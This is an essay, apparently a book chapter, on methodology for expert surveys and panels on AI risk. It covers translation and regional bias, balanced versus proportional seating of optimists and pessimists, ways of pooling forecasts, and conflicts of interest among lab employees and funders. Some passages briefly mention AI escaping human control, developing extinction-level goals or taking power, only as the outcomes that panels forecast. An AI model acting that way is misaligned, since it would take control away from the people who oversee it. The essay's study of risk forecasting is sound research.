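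Questions about one country's economy can put off people who live elsewhere. Members of the Longitudinal Panel forecast AI's share of US electricity use, the share of US working hours that AI will assist, and the share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars. American data are often better, which makes the forecasts easier to score. But an economist in Nairobi would have to research an unfamiliar labour market to answer, instead of using what they know about their own.

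Definitions of harm can have the same bias. The Delphi study's $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe is about 0.3% of the annual output of the United States, but more than the annual output of most African countries. On the financial scale alone, the complete collapse of a small economy would not have counted as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues also adapted their list of vulnerable sectors from a North American classification, and their definition of the national security sector mentions the Marine Corps and the National Guard.

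The payment service for the 2023 Expert Survey did not allow some participants to receive money, and the invitation warned that only charitable donations would be available in some countries. This may have reduced responses from those countries, since offering $50 substantially increased replies in the pilot.

Political risk is harder to measure. The Delphi study's severity scale listed "authoritarian lock-in" and a "total surveillance state" among the catastrophic outcomes. Someone who works for a government or a state-backed laboratory might not want to tell a foreign team how likely they think these are, even if promised anonymity. Some would decline, and others might answer cautiously, which would be harder to detect. Still, the study's named contributors include people at Tsinghua University and at Concordia AI, an organization in Beijing.

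### Words that change meaning in translation

Translating a questionnaire creates problems, because small changes in wording can have large effects even within English. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the pooled forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so the dates should be close. The two sets of questions also had different introductions, so the switch from tasks to occupations may not account for all of the 69-year gap. But a translator who blurred this distinction could easily shift a forecast by more than the regional difference that organizers hoped to measure.

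Words for probability can also be hard to translate. The Chinese word *kěnéng*, for example, can mean either "possible" or "probably". Numerical answers avoid most of this problem, and the major AI risk surveys usually use them. Where the 2016 survey used words, it defined them with ranges, such as 61–80% for "likely" and 81–100% for "quite likely". A translator can keep those ranges even if the words have no exact equivalent.

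Other scales lack this protection. Delphi panelists rated how vulnerable each group was on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely". If the translation of "highly vulnerable" sounded stronger than the English, respondents would choose it less often, and people in their country would appear less worried.

"Safety" and "security" are especially hard to translate. In English, AI safety usually refers to preventing accidents and unintended behaviour, and security to protection against attackers. Chinese commonly uses one word, *ānquán*, for both, as Spanish does with *seguridad*. The Delphi study has one category of risk called "Privacy & security", another about "AI system safety", and a sector called "National Security". A literal Chinese translation would use *ānquán* in all three. A respondent who said they were very worried about AI *ānquán* might mean a data leak, a cyberattack or a system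 that escapes human control.

Survey questions should describe an event instead of using a label for it. "AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years" leaves a translator far less room for error than "a serious AI safety failure". Even English speakers may need this help. In 2023, Grace and colleagues tested two versions of a question about the priority of AI safety research, only one of which gave biased AI as an example.

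### Weighing the remedies

A translated questionnaire can reach people who would ignore an English one, but it can also create false differences between countries' answers. Organizers can check for this by recruiting bilingual researchers and randomly assigning each to one language. If the two groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the language caused the difference. Translating answers to open questions also matters, particularly in a Delphi study, where panelists are supposed to learn from each other's reasons.

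Local partners can find people whom foreign organizers have never heard of, and an invitation from a familiar institution may be easier to trust. But partners have their own networks and interests. A partner close to the government might get more replies but more guarded ones. Using two unconnected partners in the same country would give organizers some idea of how much the choice of partner matters.

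Regional reweighting is the easiest remedy, but it works badly when a region has only a few respondents. Suppose a panel has 95 members from North America and Europe, whose average estimate of the risk is 5%, and five from Asia, who answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. If the organizers want Asia to count for 35% of the result, each Asian member gets 7% of the total weight, about ten times as much as each of the other 95. The table shows how the result changes if someone with a different view replaces the Asian member who answered 20%.

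| Fifth Asian member's answer | Unweighted average | Reweighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| 60% | 5.5% | 8.7% |

Changing one person in a panel of 100 can nearly double the reweighted average. If opinions vary equally within both groups, the reweighted panel has about as much random error as an unweighted panel of 35. The Delphi study would be an even more extreme case, because weighting its regions by population would give each of its two African panelists about 9% of the total weight.

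Murphy and colleagues avoided such extreme weights by weighting the panel to match the composition of their original list. This cut the North American share by only five percentage points, too little to change most averages noticeably. The stability of the panel's results after reweighting is therefore little evidence about whether region matters.

Regional quotas address the shortage directly by requiring organizers to keep recruiting until they have enough people from each region. The United Nations takes a related approach with nationality rules for its scientific panel on AI. But a quota for Asia is easy to fill with English-speaking graduates of American universities who live in Singapore. Quotas that also cover language and place of education would prevent this, but the search would take longer.

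The right size for a quota depends on the panel's purpose. A few well-chosen people from each region may be enough to map the range of serious arguments, but reporting what a region's researchers believe takes many more. If 40% of a random sample of 17 people are concerned about AI catastrophe, the margin of error is about 23 percentage points. With 100 people, it is about 10 points. Organizers who let panelists choose their topics need to recruit even more. In the Delphi study, 120 of the 272 experts rated the risk from dangerous AI capabilities. If the panelists known to be in Asia chose that topic at the same rate as the others, only seven or eight of them rated it.

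## Equal or proportional seats for optimists and pessimists

Organizers can set quotas for opinions as well as for regions. The concerned camp gives a high probability of AI catastrophe, and the sceptical camp gives a very low one. In a proportional panel, each camp has the same share of seats as it has among experts at large. In a balanced panel, the camps have fixed shares, usually equal, whatever their size among experts. If a tenth of experts were concerned and the rest sceptical, a proportional panel of 20 would have two concerned members, and a balanced panel with equal shares would have ten. The law requires some official committees to be balanced, but research teams can choose.

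### What each kind of panel is good for

A proportional panel suits organizers who want to report what a profession believes. Random sampling produces a roughly proportional panel without anyone having to classify the experts, as long as both camps are equally willing to reply. Organizers who choose the panelists themselves need to know the size of each camp, which nobody has counted.

The best source for the proportions of optimists and pessimists is the 2023 Expert Survey. Allowing for nonresponse, the share of machine learning authors who put the risk at 10% or more could be between about a fifth and a half. Safety researchers or superforecasters would split very differently, so organizers can't work out the proportions until they decide who counts as an expert.

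Organizers can give optimists and pessimists equal seats without knowing how many experts hold each view, and doing so guarantees that someone competent will argue each side. If a tenth of experts are concerned and organizers pick ten at random, they have a 35% chance of picking no concerned experts. This is very unlikely in a mass survey, but it could ruin a small Delphi study by leaving out one side's arguments.

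The drawback of equal numbers is that readers who see eleven experts on each side may assume the whole profession is evenly split.

### False balance

Media researchers call this problem false balance, and the best-known example is climate change. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined articles on global warming that four leading US newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to the warming, which most climate scientists held, and the view that natural variation could explain it.

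Telling readers what share of experts each camp represents may not solve the problem. In experiments published in 2016 by the psychologist Derek Koehler, people saw a count of how many experts took each side of an issue. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse at distinguishing issues on which experts largely agreed from issues on which they were divided. A panel's organizers could therefore mislead people by quoting both camps equally, even if they state that one camp is small.

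The usual reply is that experts on AI risk have no comparable consensus for a balanced panel to distort. Field notes that Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, considers it effectively zero. In Field's survey, 42% of experts agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and the average answer was almost exactly neutral. Jackson and colleagues add that experts dispute how an AI catastrophe would unfold and what values to put into a model of it.

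This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses either camp as a fringe, but it doesn't justify equal seats, because a profession without a consensus can still be split 80 to 20. The size of each camp also depends on where organizers draw the boundaries. People who put the risk at 10% or more are at least a large minority of machine learning authors, but people who consider catastrophe very likely are much rarer. Even among the 59 safety leaders surveyed before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, only nine gave extinction or disempowerment a probability of 70% or more. Reserving half of a panel for people with estimates that high would create false balance.

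### A panel of eleven and eleven

The Forecasting Research Institute built a balanced panel in 2023 to study why thoughtful people disagree about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organizers chose 11 concerned and 11 sceptical participants, who spent eight weeks forecasting and debating. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organizers defined this as human extinction or a collapse so deep that the population or the world economy stays tiny for at least a million years.

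The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In the tournament, they had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had impressed the organizers or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to cooperate.

For the concerned group, the organizers wanted people they expected to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew the subject. Several people they chose had strong forecasting records.

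The organizers used different admission tests for the two groups. The sceptics had already recorded a forecast about extinction, but the organizers had to guess what the concerned group would say about a slightly broader event. When all 22 participants answered the main question, five gave forecasts outside the intended ranges. Two sceptics started at 1.5% and 3%, and three concerned participants started at 4%, 9% and exactly 10%.

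The thresholds also excluded people with intermediate estimates. Someone who shared the Expert Survey's median estimate of 5% would have qualified for neither group. Excluding them makes sense in a study of disagreement, but it means the 22 participants are not a sample of any profession.

Although the two groups had equal seats, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The organizers had asked the sceptics to read a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history, along with other material on AI risk.

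The organizers had selected a divided panel, and it was almost as divided at the end. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said that governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously, a reason unrelated to the debate.

### How the seats determine the answer

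Rosenberg and colleagues report the two medians separately. The table shows what an organizer would get by combining them into one number, assuming every concerned panelist answers 20% and every sceptic answers 0.12%.

| Seats for the concerned camp | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 20% | 18.0% | 12.8% |

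The mean rises by about 0.2 percentage points for each extra 1% of the seats that go to the concerned camp. The geometric mean of odds rises by a constant factor. The camps' odds are 0.25 and 0.0012, so if the concerned camp has a share *s* of the seats, the pooled odds are 0.25<sup>*s*</sup> × 0.0012<sup>1 − *s*</sup>. Each extra tenth of the seats multiplies the pooled odds by about 1.7. The median stays at 0.12% while the concerned camp has less than half of the seats, and jumps to 20%, about 167 times as high, once it has more than half. At exactly half, the median is by convention the midpoint between the two middle answers.

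The jump is less abrupt with real camps because opinions vary within each one. Rosenberg and colleagues list all 22 final forecasts, so readers can reweight them. The median is 1.1% if the concerned group has 40% of the weight, 2.2% if it has 50%, and 9% if it has 60%. The 2.2% median falls between the forecasts of the most worried sceptic (2%) and the least worried member of the concerned group (2.4%), so hardly anyone on the panel holds a view close to it.

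With equal weights, the mean of the 22 forecasts is 11.9% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.2%. The geometric mean depends heavily on two sceptics who answered one in a million. If they had given the median sceptic's answer of 0.12%, it would have been 2.2%.

An organizer could set the mean anywhere between 0.12% and 20% by choosing how many seats each camp gets. Giving the concerned camp a quarter of the seats, for example, would produce a mean of about 5%. A single number from a balanced panel therefore reflects its seat shares at least as much as its members' knowledge. Recruiting more people in the same proportions would not help, particularly since members of a camp tend to share the same reasons and make the same mistakes.

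Proportional panels have a milder version of this problem. If organizers know only that the concerned camp is between 20% and 51% of the profession, and treat everyone else as a typical sceptic, the mean could be anywhere from 4.1% to 10.3%, and the geometric mean of odds from 0.35% to 1.8%. Better surveys would narrow those ranges by measuring the camp's true share more precisely. They couldn't show that 50% was the right share for a balanced panel, because organizers don't choose that figure to match the profession.

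### Whether to combine divided experts at all

Keith (1996) argued in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* that analysts should seldom merge the views of experts who disagree deeply. Keith was writing about climate change, but the argument applies to any divided field.

The share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct, because the share depends on who entered the field, who trained them and whom the organizers invited. Analysts could try to give better experts more weight, but they would have to judge who understands the problem best, which is hard to separate from judging who is right.

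Keith instead proposes working out what each view implies for the decision. Nobody needs a combined number if every view leads to the same decision, and if they don't, a combined number hides the disagreement that the decision-maker most needs to know about.

Suppose a safety rule is worthwhile only if the probability of existential catastrophe is at least 0.1%. Both medians from the 2023 panel are above that, so the dispute doesn't affect the decision. If the threshold were 30%, both medians would be too low to justify the rule. The dispute matters for rules with thresholds between the two medians, 0.12% and 20%. Even then, people may agree on policy without agreeing on the risk. One sceptic thought a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die warranted the same policy response as a 25% chance.

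Defenders of combining estimates reply that decision-makers need a number. A minister who rejects a rule has in effect judged the risk too low to justify it, even if nobody wrote down a probability. If experts don't supply an estimate, someone who knows less will. Climate researchers had this argument in the early 2000s, when some contributors to the UN's climate reports wanted to attach probabilities to their projections. Supporters warned that politicians would otherwise make their own estimates to suit their politics.

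Somebody has to weigh the camps against each other, as the reply says, but that doesn't mean the organizers should do it through the number of seats. A decision-maker who wants to minimize expected losses can average the two medians, weighting each by how likely they think that camp is to be right. Someone who considers the camps equally credible gets the 10.1% in the table, while someone who thinks the sceptics are nine times as likely to be right gets 2.1%. Both can calculate their figure from the two medians, but neither can recover the medians from a single pooled figure.

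### What to publish instead

The easiest alternative is to report each camp separately, along with how the organizers chose its members and the best available estimate of its size. Listing every individual's answer is better still. Morgan and Keith did this in a 1995 study of 16 climate scientists, which showed each person's probability distribution for future warming. Readers could see that only one scientist expected far less warming than the others. Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) treats combining judgements as sensible in only some cases.

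Organizers can also publish results under several weightings to show whether a conclusion depends on the weights. Suppose a safety rule is worthwhile if the risk is at least 1%. Using the mean, the rule passes if the concerned camp gets at least 4.4% of the weight. Using the geometric mean of odds, that camp needs about 40%. Between those two weights, the decision depends on the method of averaging.

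CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, recommends that policymakers ask not only for the probability of a risk but also how strong the evidence is for and against its occurring. Experts can then report belief, which measures the support for the event, and plausibility, which is 100% minus the support against it. An expert who saw 2% support for a catastrophe and 60% against would report a range from 2% to 40%, and the width of the range would show how much they did not know.

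A single probability doesn't show that kind of ignorance. One sceptic on the 2023 panel, whose final forecast was one in a million, admitted to revising the number of zeros with very little logic. Another set a forecast higher than their own reasoning implied, partly because 2100 was too far away to have any idea what would happen. Both might well have reported wide ranges if asked for them.

### The seismic hazard guidelines

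The most ambitious alternative comes from earthquake science. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) recounts that two studies of earthquake hazard had produced significantly different results. The NRC, the Department of Energy and an electricity industry research institute asked a seven-member group, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), for guidance. The committee concluded that results commonly differed because of how the studies had used their experts, not because of the science.

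In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), the committee proposes that a study should represent the centre, body and range of the interpretations that the wider informed technical community would hold if it carried out the study itself. The centre is the best estimate, the body is where most of the probability lies, and the range extends to the least likely interpretations that are still defensible.

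To achieve this, the guidelines separate two roles. A proponent argues for a particular model, and an evaluator weighs all the models, including those they dislike. Experts may present their own theories as proponents, but they must then act as evaluators and describe the whole community's uncertainty. An integrator, either one person or a small team, turns these evaluations into a final distribution and takes responsibility for it. The NRC recognizes four levels of study, and the most elaborate uses a full panel of evaluators and a facilitator.

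If the experts perform the evaluator role well, the split of seats matters much less. A panel of nine sceptics and one concerned expert should describe roughly the same range of views as a panel with the opposite split. The integrator still has to decide how much probability each interpretation deserves, but must do so openly and give reasons, whereas in an ordinary average the weights follow automatically from who is on the panel.

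It is uncertain how well this would work for AI. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well, which is encouraging because an evaluator has to do that first. Deciding which estimates are "defensible" would be harder. Seismologists can use shared earthquake records and physics to rule out many models, but the two AI groups disagreed about what counts as evidence. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for forecasting. An evaluator would have to take a position on this disagreement before deciding which estimates to include.

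The resulting range would also be extremely wide. The 2023 panel's final forecasts ran from 0.0001% to 55%, and an integrator might struggle to justify excluding either end. Such a range would reflect the dispute accurately but wouldn't make a decision much easier.

### Sorting people into camps

Separate reporting and balanced seating both require organizers to sort people into camps, which they can do by prior estimate, self-description or nomination.

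Prior estimates are the easiest to check, but a person's camp can depend on the question. Someone who gives a 30% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI might give only a 6% chance of extinction, perhaps because they expect AI systems to take power and leave some people alive. If the threshold for pessimists were 10%, this person would count as a pessimist only on the first question.

The question's deadline matters just as much. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The sceptics mostly expected the damage later. Their median year for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. With a deadline of 3023 instead of 2100, many participants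 would have been hard to sort into the two groups.

Asking people to describe themselves is easy, but they use the labels differently. Many of the sceptics considered themselves concerned about AI, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". "Optimist" and "pessimist" are even less reliable labels, because the concerned group, the supposed pessimists, was more hopeful than the sceptics on one question. The concerned group gave a median probability of 38% to a future in which powerful AI is in use by 2100 and people are very satisfied with their lives (above 8 on a 10-point scale). The sceptics' median was 13.5%, although the two groups' answers overlapped considerably.

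Nomination is a good way to find people who can argue well for a position, but nominators may define the position too narrowly. Open Philanthropy's staff, for example, might think of people whose arguments they found persuasive. One critic of the 2026 summit's survey listed five clusters of people who worry about existential risk, including campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning researchers and a group around the AI company Anthropic. The critic suggested checking whether organizers had invited the people in each cluster who disagreed most with the prevailing view. Organizers could apply the same test to the sceptics.

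Critics who focus on present harms, such as biased algorithms, surveillance and poor working conditions, do not belong in either camp. They often regard extinction as a distraction and may refuse to estimate its probability. Organizers who sort people by estimate would probably put these critics with the sceptics, next to people who expect AI to do little harm of any kind. Yet many of them, like much of the concerned camp, want strict regulation.

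*Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper that analyses debates about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, found that disputes about existential risk and disputes about jobs rest on different premises. A person can therefore be alarmed about one and calm about the other without inconsistency, and a single scale from worried to relaxed can't represent such views.

For a panel meant to map the debate, it may be better to allocate seats by argument than by camp. Rosenberg and colleagues identified four main points of dispute:

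- how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced system
- how well society will respond to the danger

Two sceptics who both put the risk at 0.1% may disagree with the concerned camp on different points. One may expect slow progress, while the other expects rapid progress and effective regulation. Each deserves a seat, because neither can make the other's case.

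Critics of AI's present harms could fill some of the seats for experts on society's response, since they study how companies and governments have handled harm from AI so far. If they decline to give a probability of extinction, organizers should report this and not count it as a low estimate.

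## Employees of frontier AI companies and other panelists with a stake

Many of the people who know most about advanced AI also depend on it for a living. Employees of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, often own shares in them. Some safety researchers have jobs only because donors consider AI dangerous. Both groups have a conflict of interest, a financial or other stake that could make a person less objective or give someone an unfair advantage. An organizer who turned away everyone with a stake would have trouble finding people who know the subject.

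### What lab employees know

Lab employees see models before anyone else. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it, and the model that proved a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous math problems) in September 2026 was also unreleased. This advantage may grow. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on what labs would do with models that can speed up AI research, half expected labs to keep them for internal use and only four expected a public release. One former lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries, which would make the models worth more to a lab than to its customers.

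Employees also know what their company plans to train next and see how its safeguards work in practice. They may hear about failures long before outsiders do.

Inside information can change forecasts substantially. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who follow the subject full-time, describe how they responded by moving their forecasts earlier by a year or more. The most bullish of them had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a lab's entire human research staff would arrive before 2029. After METR's estimate, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

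This kind of knowledge is less useful for longer-range forecasts. Seeing a model six months early helps with a question about next year, but much less with one about 2100.

### How a stake can distort a judgement

Motivational bias occurs when people's judgement is shifted, knowingly or not, by what they want to be true or want others to believe. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) gives the example of software developers, who often underestimate how long a project will take even when nobody is pressing them to be optimistic.

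Some purely cognitive errors are easy to correct. People who rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone usually accept that they were wrong once someone explains the logic. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt consider every motivational bias in risk analysis hard to correct. Three of the five they list are especially relevant to AI:

- Wishful thinking makes people overestimate the probability of something they want.
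- Excessive caution makes them overestimate the probability of harm, because they would rather be too careful than not careful enough.
- Support for a particular decision can lead them to shift any estimate that bears on it. The evidence for this bias is only anecdotal.

A lab engineer might be prone to wishful thinking, a safety researcher to excessive caution, and anyone with firm views on regulation to the third bias. The table shows how a lab employee's situation is likely to affect their answers.

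| Influence | Effect on forecasts of AI progress | Effect on estimates of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the company | Faster | Lower |
| Company hype | Faster | Unclear, because a dangerous product also sounds powerful |
| Fear of regulation | Slower, if rapid progress would prompt new rules | Lower |
| Justifying one's career | Faster | Lower for people who build models, higher for people who work on safety |
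| Selection of believers into labs | Faster | Unclear, because believers in powerful AI may welcome it or fear it |
| Confidentiality | Slower, if employees answer as if they knew only public facts | Unclear |
| Non-disparagement terms | Little effect | Lower, at least in public |

Most of these influences should make employees expect faster progress, but their combined effect on risk estimates is impossible to predict. An organizer therefore can't correct an employee's risk estimate by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

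Owning shares could affect employees' answers in two ways. They may want the risk to be low, and they may want investors and regulators to think it is low. The second motive should be weak on a large anonymous panel, where one answer will not affect the share price, but anonymity does not weaken the first.

Contracts can keep employees quiet even after they leave. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreements had barred departing employees from criticizing the company, and that those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Confidentiality agreements are more common. They allow an employee to give a probability but not the reasons for it, which is a particular problem in a Delphi study.

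### Stakes outside the labs

Safety researchers at nonprofits have a stake in the opposite answer. Evidence that the risk is negligible would discourage their donors and undermine years of their work.

Academics may gain from scepticism. If larger models keep improving, research on other approaches loses value, and few universities can afford enough computing power to compete with the labs. Social pressure matters too. A professor told Field and colleagues that academics see a failure to criticize as a sign of ignorance, and a PhD student said that people who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk looking like crackpots. (In an intelligence explosion, AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still, at an accelerating pace.)

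Consultants' interests depend on what they sell. Those who help companies adopt AI benefit if clients expect rapid progress and manageable risks, while those who audit AI systems benefit if clients are worried.

Professional forecasters also have a stake, at least in whether AI will replace them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to the Forecasting Research Institute's description of superforecasters as "bullish" about AI's prospects of outperforming them. The company has long argued that the best forecasts will come from superforecasters working with AI. Its objection may be right, but it has a financial interest in the question because it sells superforecasters' work.

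The organizations that pay for expert panels also have interests. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. It also funded the 2023 panel of concerned and sceptical participants, and its staff suggested some of the concerned participants. A funder can influence a panel's results without altering the data, by choosing which studies to support or by recommending participants. There is little sign that the grant for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel produced alarming forecasts. Murphy and colleagues report that the vast majority of that panel's early forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

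### Do lab employees answer differently?

In an early comparison, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from labs, universities and civil society whether labs should adopt each of 50 practices, such as outside audits and risk assessments before release. On average, lab employees agreed more strongly than either of the other groups, though they should have been the least enthusiastic if fear of regulation had dominated their answers. But the organizers had chosen whom to invite, and a person can support a practice without wanting a law that requires it. The survey also did not ask for probabilities of catastrophe.

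Field and colleagues conducted more recent and more detailed interviews in August and September 2025. They invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. Of those 25, seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

The lab employees and academics differed on whether AI would soon automate AI research and set off explosive growth. Most lab employees saw a fairly clear path to automation through steady improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles, such as the need for AI systems to have original ideas or recognize good ones. All the lab employees said that their colleagues regularly discussed AI that improves itself, whereas academics had often given it little thought. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one lab researcher expected change to be gradual.

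*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) lists three explanations that interview participants gave for why lab employees expect faster progress than others do. People who believe in the technology are more likely to join labs, people inside labs see progress first-hand, and labs have an incentive to exaggerate to investors. A panel organizer would want to respond to each differently, since first-hand experience is a reason to trust lab employees and an incentive to exaggerate is a reason not to. But all three would produce the same divide, so the organizer cannot tell from the interviews which of them are correct.

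Following researchers who move from universities to labs would help. If they expected rapid progress before they moved, selection is the better explanation. If their forecasts changed only afterwards, experience or company culture is the better explanation. Former lab employees are also informative, because they have the experience but no longer answer to the employer. The four in this study had mixed views, but four people are too few to support a conclusion.

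The sample has other weaknesses. Ten of the 25 participants came through referrals or the researchers' contacts at an AI safety training programme, and the researchers used an AI model to do the sorting for the published group comparisons.

The divide was much smaller in the Longitudinal Panel. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the first three waves, reports 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups on questions about AI progress. Only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

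This is weak evidence about frontier labs, however. Only 20 of the panel's 76 industry experts worked at leading AI companies, and lab employees had been unusually reluctant to join. The industry group's average could hide a large difference between those 20 and everyone else. The two studies also covered different questions, and people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about whether progress will become explosive.

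### Lab leaders against the expert panel

The heads of AI companies have the largest stakes, and their forecasts in 2024 and 2025 were much bolder than the panel's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk of xAI agreed with a social media post predicting that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. The panel's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030.

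Some of these forecasts can now be checked.

| Source | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years | Still open, with no large effect on employment by October 2026 |
| Median expert, 2025 | 60% chance that AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | An OpenAI model proved one in September 2026 |
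| All experts, 2025 | 23% expect AI to master the FrontierMath test by the end of 2030 | Top score of 94% by September 2026 |
| Median expert, late 2025 | Top score of 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Median expert, spring 2026 | By the end of 2026, AI has an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

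The experts were far too cautious about mathematics and programming. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts had only slightly raised their expectations of AI's effect on society and that their median date for AGI was still 2050.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were generally slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

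AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is less favorable. By early September 2026 it had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as missed, including three from Musk, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The two assessments differ partly because they treat late predictions differently. If a leader predicts something for December and it happens the following June, the Ledger records a miss, while Todd would call the forecast slightly optimistic. Neither used a random sample of predictions, and the Ledger picks the most prominent ones. Todd, a member of the Longitudinal Panel, also has a reputation at stake because he argued in early 2025 that AGI could well arrive by 2030.

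People who warn about AI for a living have made a similar error. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by a group that includes Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, describes AI rapidly and dangerously taking over AI research. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

These results show that a person with a stake can still be the better forecaster. A forecaster's typical error depends on both bias and random error:

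typical error² = bias² + random error²

Suppose a lab employee's forecasts are six months too early on average, with a random error of another six months. The typical error is √(36 + 36), or about 8.5 months. An outsider with no bias but a random error of 24 months is much less accurate. Averaging forecasts reduces random error but not a bias that everyone shares, so the average of 25 such employees would be wrong by about 6.1 months, and the average of 25 independent outsiders by 4.8. A large panel of insiders can therefore be less accurate than a large panel of outsiders, even when each insider is more accurate than each outsider.

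The example assumes that outsiders' errors cancel out. Their errors about recent AI progress did not, because most outsiders erred in the same direction. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey were among the exceptions. Their median forecasts for 2025 were close on several tests, although they underestimated the top score on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points.

As with other forecasters, company leaders' record on AI progress does not show whether their estimates of catastrophe are any better.

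### What lab employees said in public in 2026

Events in 2026 are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the common suspicion among critics that lab employees play down the danger of their own work.

In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. By August, 1,224 people had signed, and Field notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had formally endorsed the statement.

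The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Coxon accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the probability of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

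That estimate is far above the Longitudinal Panel's, whose median expert gave a 5% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050, even if progress was rapid. Hubinger's probability was at least twice as high, for a much worse event and a period less than half as long. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports estimates of 10–25% from Amodei and about 20% from Musk, though for less clearly defined outcomes.

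On the opposing reading, alarm also serves the companies. A warning that a product could end civilization implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may impress investors. Rules that bind every developer could protect the leading companies from smaller rivals, and a company that talks about danger may look more responsible than one that doesn't. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, told his followers that technology companies have often said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states.

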